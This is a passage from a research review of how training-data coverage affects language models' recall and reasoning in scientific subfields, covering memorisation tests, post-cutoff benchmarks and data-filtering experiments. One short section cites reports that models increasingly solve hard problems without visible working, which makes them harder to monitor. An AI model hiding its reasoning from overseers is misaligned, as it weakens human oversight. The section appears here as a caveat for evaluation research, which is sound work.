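Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, all from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in both Arabic and English and collected eight answers per question. They labelled a fact "known" to a model if at least 75% of the answers were right, "weak" if at least 25% were, and "unknown" otherwise. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

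At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that models spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This finding is much weaker than it looks because much of it follows from the definition of "unknown", as Aijaz and colleagues partly concede. With eight answers per fact, a fact counts as unknown only if at most one answer is right, so at least 87.5% of the answers are wrong by definition, though the reported figure is higher.

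Comparing the same model with more and less reasoning avoids this circularity. On a sample of about 150,000 facts, the team varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

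Twenty times as much reasoning raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. These gains may be overstated, because almost half of the high-effort answers ran out of tokens before the model finished reasoning, and the team excluded questions for which most answers failed this way.

Model size mattered more than reasoning. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, got 6.5% of the Arabic facts right without reasoning and 9.0% with it, while Gemma-4-31B got 12.9% right without reasoning.

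The models also tended to lack the same facts. When models from different families were compared in pairs, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. Large sets overlap a lot by chance, but the overlap was greater than chance in every pair. Aijaz and colleagues suggest a shared gap in the training data, although they didn't examine any corpus. The facts come from a single cultural domain, not science, and some come from pages with few readers. A subfield whose results appear in a handful of papers may still pose the same problem.

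### When extra reasoning helps recall

Other researchers have found that reasoning can help a lot with recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* describes ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some websites give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. An answer counts as complete only if it includes every verified account. Reasoning raised the rate of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and by 13 points for gpt-oss-120B. In the Qwen3.5 family, it raised the rate by 0.7 to 4.4 points for models with 9 billion or more parameters and slightly lowered it for the two smallest.

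Reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score by about 13 points on one test and by less than 5 on the other. With reasoning on, the model gave at least one verified account, and no wrong one, for about three quarters of the ElephantBench questions, whereas about three quarters of the Arabic questions were unknown to it. Reasoning may help a model retrieve facts that it has stored but can't produce immediately, and do little to supply facts that it never stored.

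Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this idea on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete the passage leading up to it without reasoning. They then asked four differently worded questions about each fact, two of them reversed so that the model had to name the subject instead of the object. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without reasoning, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Some of the recoveries in the second group may be educated guesses, or stored facts that the passage test missed.

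A simplified calculation shows how this produces both results. It assumes that reasoning recovers half of the facts a model has stored but can't recall directly, and none that it never stored. On one set of 100 facts, the model recalls 70 directly, has stored 28 others and lacks 2. Reasoning raises its score from 70 to 84. On another set of 100, it recalls 8, has stored 6 others and lacks 86. Reasoning raises its score from 8 to 11.

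According to Calderon and colleagues, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones, so the gap fell from about 21 points to 12.5. The effect of exposure would therefore look smaller in a test that allows reasoning than in one that doesn't. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and models are unlikely to have stored anything close to 95% of the measurements in specialist journals.

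### Why thinking brings facts back

Reasoning helps models answer even questions like "When did this museum open?", which involve no steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall*, one of which is that the model gets to do more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Real reasoning did better still when they allowed the model many attempts at each question.

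The other reason reasoning helps is that recalling one fact can help the model recall a related one. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt with the answer removed, and the model still answered correctly. Meaningless text of similar length did not help.

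Reasoning can introduce errors because the model generates the related facts itself and may invent them. When every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained in comparisons of different attempts at the same question.

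Thin coverage of a subfield could therefore hurt recall in two ways. The model is less likely to have stored the answer, and it has fewer related facts that might help it recall it. Any related facts it does generate are also more likely to be false. Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare subfields, so this is only a prediction.

Developers may still be able to improve this kind of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions and found that the models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default. Reinforcement learning on such questions improved their recall. Such training could raise scores on rare facts without any change in the pretraining corpus, but only for facts the models have already stored.

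### Better reasoning can widen the gap

When a question needs both specialist facts and a derivation, better reasoning can widen the accuracy gap between well-covered and thinly covered subfields. Suppose a question needs *n* specialist facts, and the model recalls each with probability *r* and then derives the answer correctly with probability *d*. If these steps are independent and the model has no other way to reach the answer, its expected accuracy is *r*ⁿ × *d*.

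Take questions that need one specialist fact, so *n* = 1, and two subfields with *r* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3:

| | Well-covered subfield (*r* = 0.9) | Thinly covered subfield (*r* = 0.3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning (*d* = 0.5) | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Strong reasoning (*d* = 0.95) | 86% | 29% | 57 points |

Models that reason badly fail many questions in both subfields for reasons unrelated to coverage. Once models reason well, recall is the main limit on their accuracy. When questions need no specialist facts (*n* = 0), the gap between the subfields is zero at any level of reasoning. When questions need two (*n* = 2), models with strong reasoning reach 77% accuracy in one subfield and 9% in the other.

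The results from Calderon and colleagues suggest the opposite, because reasoning also raises *r*, especially for rare facts. If it raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the thinly covered subfield and left it at 0.9 in the well-covered one, the gap on one-fact questions with strong reasoning would be 29 points, about the same as with weak reasoning. Whether better reasoning makes coverage matter more or less therefore depends on the questions and on how much the model has stored. Nobody appears to have measured this for scientific subfields.

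### Whether reasoning skill depends on coverage

Reasoning itself could depend on the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three small open models on simple arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, the corpus used to train them. The largest model, GPT-J-6B, was given two worked examples and asked to multiply a number below 100 by a number up to 50. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. On addition problems, where the model was much more accurate overall, the gap was 17 points.

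Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J-6B scored more than 20 points higher with 24. Even their "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so missing text does not explain the gap. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply and may explain part of it. The finding dates from a time when models answered without working through the steps, whereas the agents in *TheoPhysEval* could write programs to do their arithmetic.

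Later work suggests that what matters for reasoning is how often a model has seen a method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which training documents contributed most to a model's answers. To find out exactly, they would have had to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is far too expensive. Instead they used an approximation called an influence function. For a document *x* and an answer with log-probability *f*, the influence is

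*I*(*x*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*),

where *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the model's current parameters. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training, and its product with ∇*f* estimates how much that shift would change the log-probability of the answer.

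Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They found the answer in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. A wider search found answers to individual steps of most of the arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them had little influence.

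The influential documents for the mathematical questions usually showed how to solve that type of problem. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, at least one of the larger model's 100 most influential documents gave the method as a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. The factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another.

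The study covers only simple mathematics, and its 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such easy questions. They also measured how documents affect an answer's probability, which is only a stand-in for accuracy.

Two follow-ups trained models on data with no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of sequence strengthened different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used such data as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics, and found that the models then learned more from the ordinary text. Models can evidently learn some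 reasoning skills without text about any subfield.

The volume of a subfield's text is a poor guide to how well a language model will answer derivation questions, because some of the methods needed also appear in other fields. A language model can learn the square-root law for random walks from texts outside polymer physics. The tube model, which treats a long chain in a molten polymer as wriggling through a tube formed by its neighbours, appears mainly in polymer texts. In its basic form, it predicts that viscosity grows with the cube of chain length, so doubling the length makes the melt 8 times as viscous. Measurements give a power of about 3.4, which means an increase of between 10 and 11 times. A language model trained on texts that describe the tube model but not the measurements can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer.

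## Tests that tell recalled answers from reasoned ones

A single score can't separate recalled answers from reasoned ones, so researchers change the question, or what the model has to work with, and compare the answers. Five such tests are useful for studying training-data coverage. Each can rule out one explanation for a correct answer, but each can also mislead, so an evaluator needs more than one.

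### Changing the question

The easiest test is to reword a question and ask it again. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text the model has already seen, which typically works only when the wording changes little. A model that has memorised a question in this sense should fail a heavily reworded version.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this idea to 100 questions in six subjects from the MMLU exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once in entirely different words and once describing the main people or things without naming them. Six models answered the original and both rewrites. The paper assumed that a model relying purely on reasoning would be no less accurate on the rewrites.

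Rewording a question does not reliably separate recalled answers from reasoned ones. A model that reasons well can still score lower if the new wording adds a step. For example, if a question calls polystyrene "the plastic in foam cups", the model must first identify the plastic, and it may get that wrong. A steady score doesn't prove reasoning either. A model that has stored 34.5 °C as the theta temperature, from several differently worded sources, will give it however the question is phrased, so rewording detects only word-for-word memory.

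A stronger test changes the question so that the answer changes too. In the earlier question about polystyrene chains at the theta temperature, one sample's chains were four times as long as the other's, so their ends were twice as far apart. If the chains are instead nine times as long, their ends are three times as far apart. A model that still answers "twice" is very probably repeating a stored answer, so the evaluator should record which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

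Some changes to a question require the model to know an extra fact. If the examiner swaps the solvent for one in which chains swell, the answer to the original question becomes about 2.3, because the distance now grows with roughly the 0.59 power of chain length. A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know this exponent.

The changed question can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, altered the numbers in school maths problems. For example, 15 might become 212 (13 × 15 + 17), a decimal or a binary number. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Most of this 56-point drop could come from harder arithmetic rather than memorisation, because accuracy on the formulas alone, without the story, also fell, from 89.8% to 39.3%.

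*MemoReason* (2026) has a better control. The researchers replaced names and other entities in a document with invented ones, then asked models questions that required reasoning about the document. When the replacement changed the answer, all nine models did significantly worse than on the original document. They lost around 10 points on inference questions, and six of them lost 5 to 7 points on arithmetic. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. Invented names alone therefore don't seem to explain the losses. The models had apparently been getting some help from memory, even though they had the document.

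These tests don't help with questions that only require recalling a value. Asking for the theta temperature in a different solvent, for example, just tests recall of another value.

### Asking about results from after the cutoff

A model can't recall a result that was first published after its training data ended. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws its 405 questions from experimental papers published after March 31, 2025. The questions cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each one describes an experiment and asks for the outcome, and the models had no web access.

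The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts in the matching subfields got about 20%. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has a single right option, guessing on those alone would score 10% to 13% overall, which is close to the lowest model score.

One problem with testing on new results is that some are easy to foresee. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. Models also did better on outcomes the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings were nearly useless for predicting their accuracy.

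A correct answer to a question about results published after a model's training cutoff rules out recall of the answer, but not recall of facts that lead to it. For example, in 2026, after the cutoff, a laboratory might publish the viscosities of two new polymer melts, one with chains twice as long as the other's. A model that has learned that viscosity grows with the 3.4 power of chain length can predict that the longer-chain melt will be 10 to 11 times as viscous. It probably learned that relation only if its training corpus covered the older literature well.

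Subfields can also differ in how predictable their results are. The experts got 26.0% of the physics questions right, 23.2% of the biology questions and only 8.8% of the chemistry questions, and chemistry tended to be the hardest area for the models too. A low score on new chemistry results is therefore a sign of thin coverage only if the model trails human chemists by more than it trails human physicists. The 33 subfields have about 12 questions each, which is too few to compare them with each other.

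A journal article from May 2025 may have been online as a preprint for a year, so the publication date does not always show when the result became available. The test also works only for models whose training data ends before the papers appeared. Sehwag and colleagues chose a date after the cutoffs of the models they tested, but a model with a 2026 cutoff may have been trained on all of the papers.

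### Supplying the facts

If a model fails because it lacks facts, supplying them should help. The evaluator asks each question twice, once closed-book and once with the necessary facts, but not the answer, in the prompt. For the chain-length question, the prompt would state that a chain at the theta temperature follows a random walk. The model would still have to work out what this means for a chain four times as long.

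Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Well-covered subfield | Sparse subfield | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Facts supplied | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Gain | 10 points | 35 points | 25 points |

The gap falls from 30 points to 5, so 25 points reflect missing facts. The remaining 5 must come from something else, perhaps harder derivations in the sparse subfield. This is the most useful of the five tests for the coverage question because it estimates how much of a difference between subfields comes from knowledge, though the estimate can be badly wrong.

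A ceiling on scores can hide part of the gap between subfields. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 90%. The score in the well-covered subfield may have stopped at 90% because it had no room to rise, in which case harder questions would have left a bigger gap. Comparing odds instead of percentages shows how much this can matter. Closed-book, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 in the well-covered subfield and 1 to 1 in the sparse one, a ratio of 4. With the facts supplied, they are 9 to 1 and about 5.7 to 1, a ratio of about 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, a third of the gap remains, compared with a sixth in percentage points. Neither scale is the correct one, but a large disagreement between them is a warning that the questions are too easy.

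Passages that state the answer are a more serious problem. In a sparse subfield, the only text containing the needed facts may be the paper that reports the result, so evaluators can easily include the result by accident. Suppose the model gets 60% of the sparse questions right from the facts alone and 100% right when the passage states the answer. If five in eight passages state it, the score is 0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 100% = 85%, as in the table. If the passages for the other subfield don't state the answers, the true gap with facts supplied is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Missing facts would then explain none of the difference between the subfields, although the table attributes 25 points to them. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same passages to a weak model that can't do the derivations. If it does well, it is probably copying the answers.

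Supplying facts in the prompt can also help a model that can already recall them. Sehwag and colleagues had experts write the background knowledge for each SciPredict question. Adding it to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average (1.2 to 5.8, depending on the model). They then turned each background item into a question and, for each model, removed the items it answered correctly, which were always more than 70% of the total. Nearly all the models did worse with the shortened list than with the full one, so part of the benefit came from facts they could already recall.

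In the invented example, some of the sparse subfield's 35 points could also come from reminding the model of facts it already knows. Supplying only the facts that the model fails to recall when asked about them directly gives a more cautious estimate. Asking the model to write its own background notes is no substitute, because this usually lowered accuracy in SciPredict.

The test doesn't work on lookup questions, because the needed fact is the answer. It works only on questions that leave something to derive, and a subfield whose exam consists mostly of lookups may have few of them.

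### Checking whether the content was in the corpus

If a search of the training corpus finds neither the question nor its answer, a model that replies correctly has probably reasoned or guessed. If the search finds them, the test is inconclusive, because the model may still have worked out the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that MMLU questions are widely available online but rightly doesn't treat this as proof that models memorised them. A search can also miss a paraphrase, so failing to find a question doesn't prove that the model never saw it.

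When outsiders can't search the corpus, the model's own probabilities offer a substitute, because a model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th one. A lower value means that the text surprised the model less.

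Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, checked that a model had learned certain scientific claims before trying to make it forget them. They wrote questions about papers in the Dolma corpus and compared them with 97 samples from papers published in 2025, too late to be in Dolma. For OLMo 3 7B, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.24 for the Dolma content and 3.88 for the later papers. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the model typically gave each token a probability of about 79% for the Dolma content and 2% for the later papers.

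The separation is very large, but exposure probably accounts for only part of it. Paul and colleagues tested their questions on OLMo 3 itself and discarded claims for which too few of its answers came close enough to the reference. A model assigns high probability to answers it gets right, so this filter lowers the NLL whether or not the model was trained on the paper. The comparison is unfair unless the 97 later samples went through the same filter.

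Answer format also matters. The questions about Dolma papers were structured, such as true-or-false or multiple choice. A model that understood the format but knew nothing would give each option equal probability, for an NLL of 0.69 on a true-or-false question and less than 1.4 on one with four options. An average of 3.88 is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the later samples also differed in format or length. When the team tried 50 open-ended questions about claims in the corpus, the average NLL was 1.39, nearly six times the average for the structured questions.

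Paul and colleagues also gave the model 10 four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. It got 227 of the 240 versions right, so it wasn't just picking a favourite letter. They concede that neither check can fully separate memorisation from generalisation. Sehwag and colleagues note that the companies' interfaces to closed models typically don't provide the probabilities needed for the likelihood check, so outsiders often can't run it on those models.

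### Reproducing a derivation and extending it

Researchers can also test a model on derivations published in physics papers and on variations that nobody has published. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 problems of the first kind, called Reproduce, and 43 of the second, called Discover. Each Discover problem changes an object or a condition in a source paper, so the paper's arguments may no longer hold.

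Zhang and colleagues gave five models a problem in which two separate collisions between the eigenvalues of a matrix merge into one. A certain sum stays finite for an isolated collision but grows without limit when the collisions merge, so a model that repeats the familiar result for isolated collisions is wrong. Only DeepSeek v4 Pro got every part of the problem right without tools.

The table shows the share of problems that each model solved completely, closed-book:

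| Model | Reproduce | Discover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% | +6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% | −9 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% | −21 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49% | 23% | −26 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% | −34 points |

A model that relied on remembered derivations should do much worse on Discover. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on it, which is good evidence that it doesn't need to have seen the derivation. Qwen3.7-Max did worse and seems to rely on remembered derivations, but its drop is harder to interpret because the two sets differ in other ways.

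The Reproduce and Discover problems differ most in their source papers. Of the 63 Reproduce problems, 26 come from seven papers written between 1997 and 2002, including some of the most famous in string theory. Of the 43 Discover problems, 37 come from papers posted in July and August 2026. A model could do worse on Discover because it has read less about those topics, even if it never relied on a stored derivation. On the six Discover problems with older sources, the five models produced 15 complete solutions in 30 attempts (50%), compared with 73 in 185 (39%) on the recent ones. This gap is what we would expect if familiarity with a topic helps, but six problems are too few to prove anything.

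The Discover problems also tend to be longer. Most have five parts, while most Reproduce problems have four, and a solution counts as complete only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right 85% of the time, independently, would solve 52% of four-part problems and 44% of five-part ones. Scoring the parts separately reduces this effect, but Qwen3.7-Max still falls from 84% to 58%. GLM-5.2 never reached a final answer on six of the Discover problems.

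In a fairer design, both versions would come from the same paper and have the same number of parts, so that they differed only in how novel the derivation was.

### Why written reasoning doesn't settle the matter

Reading the working that many models write before they answer can't replace the tests, because a model that writes none may still have reasoned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the earlier models. If such a model replies "twice" to the chain-length question with no working,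 the reader can't conclude that it remembered the answer.

A model's written steps may not be the source of its answer, either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' working at various points and made them answer immediately. They tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, on maths problems in 11 languages. On school-level problems in languages such as English and Chinese, the models were right about a fifth of the time before they had written any steps. As the researchers let the models see more of their working, most of the early gains in accuracy came before the correct answer had appeared in it.

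On competition problems, the early answers almost disappeared. For the smallest model in English, the team's score for getting answers right before writing them down, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 to 0.03. So the written steps mattered when the problems were hard for the model. The AISI result suggests that fewer and fewer problems are hard in this sense for the strongest models. An early answer doesn't prove silent reasoning, though. Liu and colleagues found signs of partial memorisation, which is unsurprising because the school problems are translations of a widely used public set.

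A model can also recall its entire working. SuperGPQA reports that strong models repeated wrong answers from exercise websites along with the same faulty explanations. Reading a derivation therefore doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

### Scoring the steps one token at a time

Nwadike and colleagues recommend evaluating the process as well as the answer. Li and colleagues' method, STIM, does this by comparing each token of the written steps with the training corpus, rather than taking them at face value.

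At each point, STIM takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities and counts how often each one follows the same preceding words in the corpus. It calculates the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and these counts. If the two rankings match, the score is close to 1, and the model was probably continuing a familiar phrase. STIM calculates two more scores in the same way, by counting how often each of the 20 tokens occurs together with words in the question and with words in the model's earlier output. The highest of the three scores is the token's memorisation score.

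In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times". The score was 0.81 for the preceding words and 0.03 for the question. The model seems to have written "5" because "appearing 5" is a common phrase, despite the careful-looking count above it.

When a step contained an error, one of the three highest-scoring tokens was wrong 57% of the time, compared with 38% for tokens chosen at random. The scores can help locate errors, but they don't reliably show whether any one token is wrong. A high score isn't in itself a sign of error. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on the original problems, but lower scores on the versions with unusual numbers or formats.

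STIM is only a partial remedy. It needs an open corpus with a search index, and Li and colleagues could name only two model families that had one, OLMo and Pythia. They also tested it on school maths, counting and capitalisation, which differ from specialist facts because the familiar patterns are very common.

Suppose that a model correctly writes "34.5" after "the theta temperature of polystyrene in cyclohexane is", and that "34.5" is the only one of its 20 candidates that ever follows those words in the corpus. This is a clear case of recall, but because the other 19 candidates tie at zero, the rank correlation is only 0.38, less than half the score in the miscounted-fruit example. For rare facts, evaluators should look at the raw counts instead, because a single match for the whole phrase is much better evidence of recall than the score.

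## Experiments that add or remove a subfield's text

A researcher with enough computing power can change a model's training data, rather than only rewording questions or adding facts to prompts. If two models' training data differ only in one subfield's text, the researcher can test both on the same questions. Question difficulty, wrong answer keys and names that hint at the answer then affect both scores alike. A comparison between two subfields uses different questions, so these factors can affect each score differently.

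### What a fair comparison needs

The models trained with and without the subfield's text should train on the same number of tokens. Otherwise the one that trains on less will be slightly worse in general, as in the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues.

The replacement text also matters. If a researcher replaces all the polymer text with the same number of tokens of recipes and football reports, the model loses polymer physics but also some practice with equations, units and scientific prose, and either loss could lower its score on polymer questions. Text from other areas of physics and chemistry would be a better replacement.

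Tests outside the subfield show whether the model got worse in general. If *A* is accuracy on the subfield's questions and *B* is accuracy on other questions of the same kind, the effect of the text is

(*A*with − *A*without) − (*B*with − *B*without).

Suppose removing polymer text lowers accuracy on polymer questions from 62% to 44%, and on other science questions from 58% to 55%. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives an estimated effect of 18 − 3 = 15 points. This can be too low, because polymer papers also contain ideas that other subfields use, such as the square-root law for random walks. If the 3-point drop came from losing those ideas, it is a real effect of removing the polymer text and shouldn't be subtracted. Testing both neighbouring and distant subfields is therefore useful.

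### Removing one area of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to this design by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on one security-sensitive area of biology. They extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of a test on the area had collected, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion.

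In the last 50 billion tokens of one version's training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that contained the listed terms but that a classifier had judged off-topic. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

The filtered models scored at chance on fill-in questions about the removed area, in which evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer on its own. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, language understanding and 53 academic subjects outside biology. This is some of the best evidence for the weak claim, because removing coverage of an area lowered accuracy there and had very little effect elsewhere.

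The original four-option test could have hidden this result. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The unfiltered model got only 50%, because the team had stopped its training at about that level. A model that knew nothing about the area but had learned to prefer long answers would have scored only 4 points lower, and a researcher might have concluded that the missing text hardly mattered. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and wrote a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. The comparison between subfields has the same problem, because models will look better informed in a subfield if its examiners tend to write longer correct answers.

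O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so they could still read and use material they had not learned. But the abstracts were meant to make the questions trivial even for a non-expert, so this shows reading comprehension, not an ability to derive answers from supplied facts.

The experiment compares a lot of text with almost none, so it does not show how accuracy would change if a subfield had half or twice as much text. The filter was also deliberately broad. It must have removed some ordinary biology that used two of the listed terms, so the models lost background knowledge along with the facts in the questions.

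### Protein models that never saw a virus

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that larger protein language models coped worse with missing training data than smaller ones did. Larger models might be expected to cope better if they can store more rare facts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in letters that researchers have hidden.

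The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a large protein database and some on the same database without viral proteins. In the strictest version, they also removed similar proteins from other organisms. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens. The models without viral data were worse at filling in viral proteins, and the gap was wider for larger models. They performed practically the same on other proteins.

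Another test had the models rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein's function, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the rank correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

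Without viral data, scaling up produced only about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins. This seems to conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues, in which larger models narrowed the gap between common names and names that appear once. The results may differ because those names were in the corpus. A larger model can learn more from a single mention, but it can't learn from text that is missing.

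The loss was very uneven. In the largest model, about 78% of the drop in the fill-in task came from one family of viruses, the one the unfiltered model predicted best. Kandpal and colleagues saw something similar with trivia, where deleting documents hurt most on the questions that had many documents to begin with. Removing text from a thinly covered subfield may therefore have almost no effect, because the model already knew little about it.

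Filtering also harmed predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable less than predictions of how well the virus functions. Stability depends largely on physics that all proteins share, so the models could presumably learn much of it from other proteins. Similarly, a model could learn the random-walk arguments used in polymer physics from text in other fields, but it would learn about theta temperatures mostly from text on polymers.

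When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing sequences, performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely, so the original loss probably did not come from a fault in the training runs. It is uncertain how far this carries over to questions in English, because nobody tested these models on questions.

### Adding fusion papers

Scientists who want a better model for their own subfield train an existing model on more text from it. If the model's test score then rises, it may have learned facts from the new text, learned the test's answer format, or practised the task itself.

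Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, worked on inertial confinement fusion, in which a driver such as a laser crushes a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it ignites. They took an open model with 49 billion parameters and trained it on 1.3 million scientific documents (about 17 billion tokens) found by searching for fusion keywords. They then fine-tuned it on about a million questions with worked answers, roughly 180,000 of them about fusion physics and the rest about general mathematics and science.

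Experts wrote a test of 250 questions, almost none of them multiple choice, and three other models graded the answers. The specialised model scored about 40 out of 100 and the original about 30, a gain of 10.7 points. The gain was 18.4 points on qualitative questions, 11.3 on stating equations, 6.4 on derivations and 4.4 on numerical calculations. Extra knowledge would produce roughly this pattern, since calculation depends less on having read about fusion. The pattern would also fit a model that had only learned to write fuller explanations.

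As the model was trained on more fusion text, its score on the science test GPQA fell, mainly because it left more and more answers unfinished. Later fine-tuning restored the score. Someone who tested the model before the fine-tuning might have concluded that the fusion papers had displaced its other knowledge, when the problem was mostly one of format.

The final model also outperformed the original on GPQA, by nearly 16%. GPQA is not a fusion test, so some of the 10.7 points probably came from the general mathematics and science questions rather than the fusion papers. Radha and colleagues acknowledge that they never trained a model with the fine-tuning alone, so they cannot tell what the 17 billion tokens contributed. The results by topic are also inconclusive. The model gained 24.8 points on plasma equations (14 questions) but only 7.4 on fusion concepts (31 questions), where the fusion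 literature should have helped more.

The team also gave two other models search tools that supplied relevant literature. Gemma 4, the smaller of the two, rose from 34.7 to about 49, a larger gain than the specialised model got from its extra training. GPT-5.4 rose from 63.2 to at most 64.5, within the margin of error. So a lack of fusion knowledge lowered Gemma 4's score, while GPT-5.4 lost most of its points for other reasons, such as mistakes in calculation.

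### Adding biology, with a control

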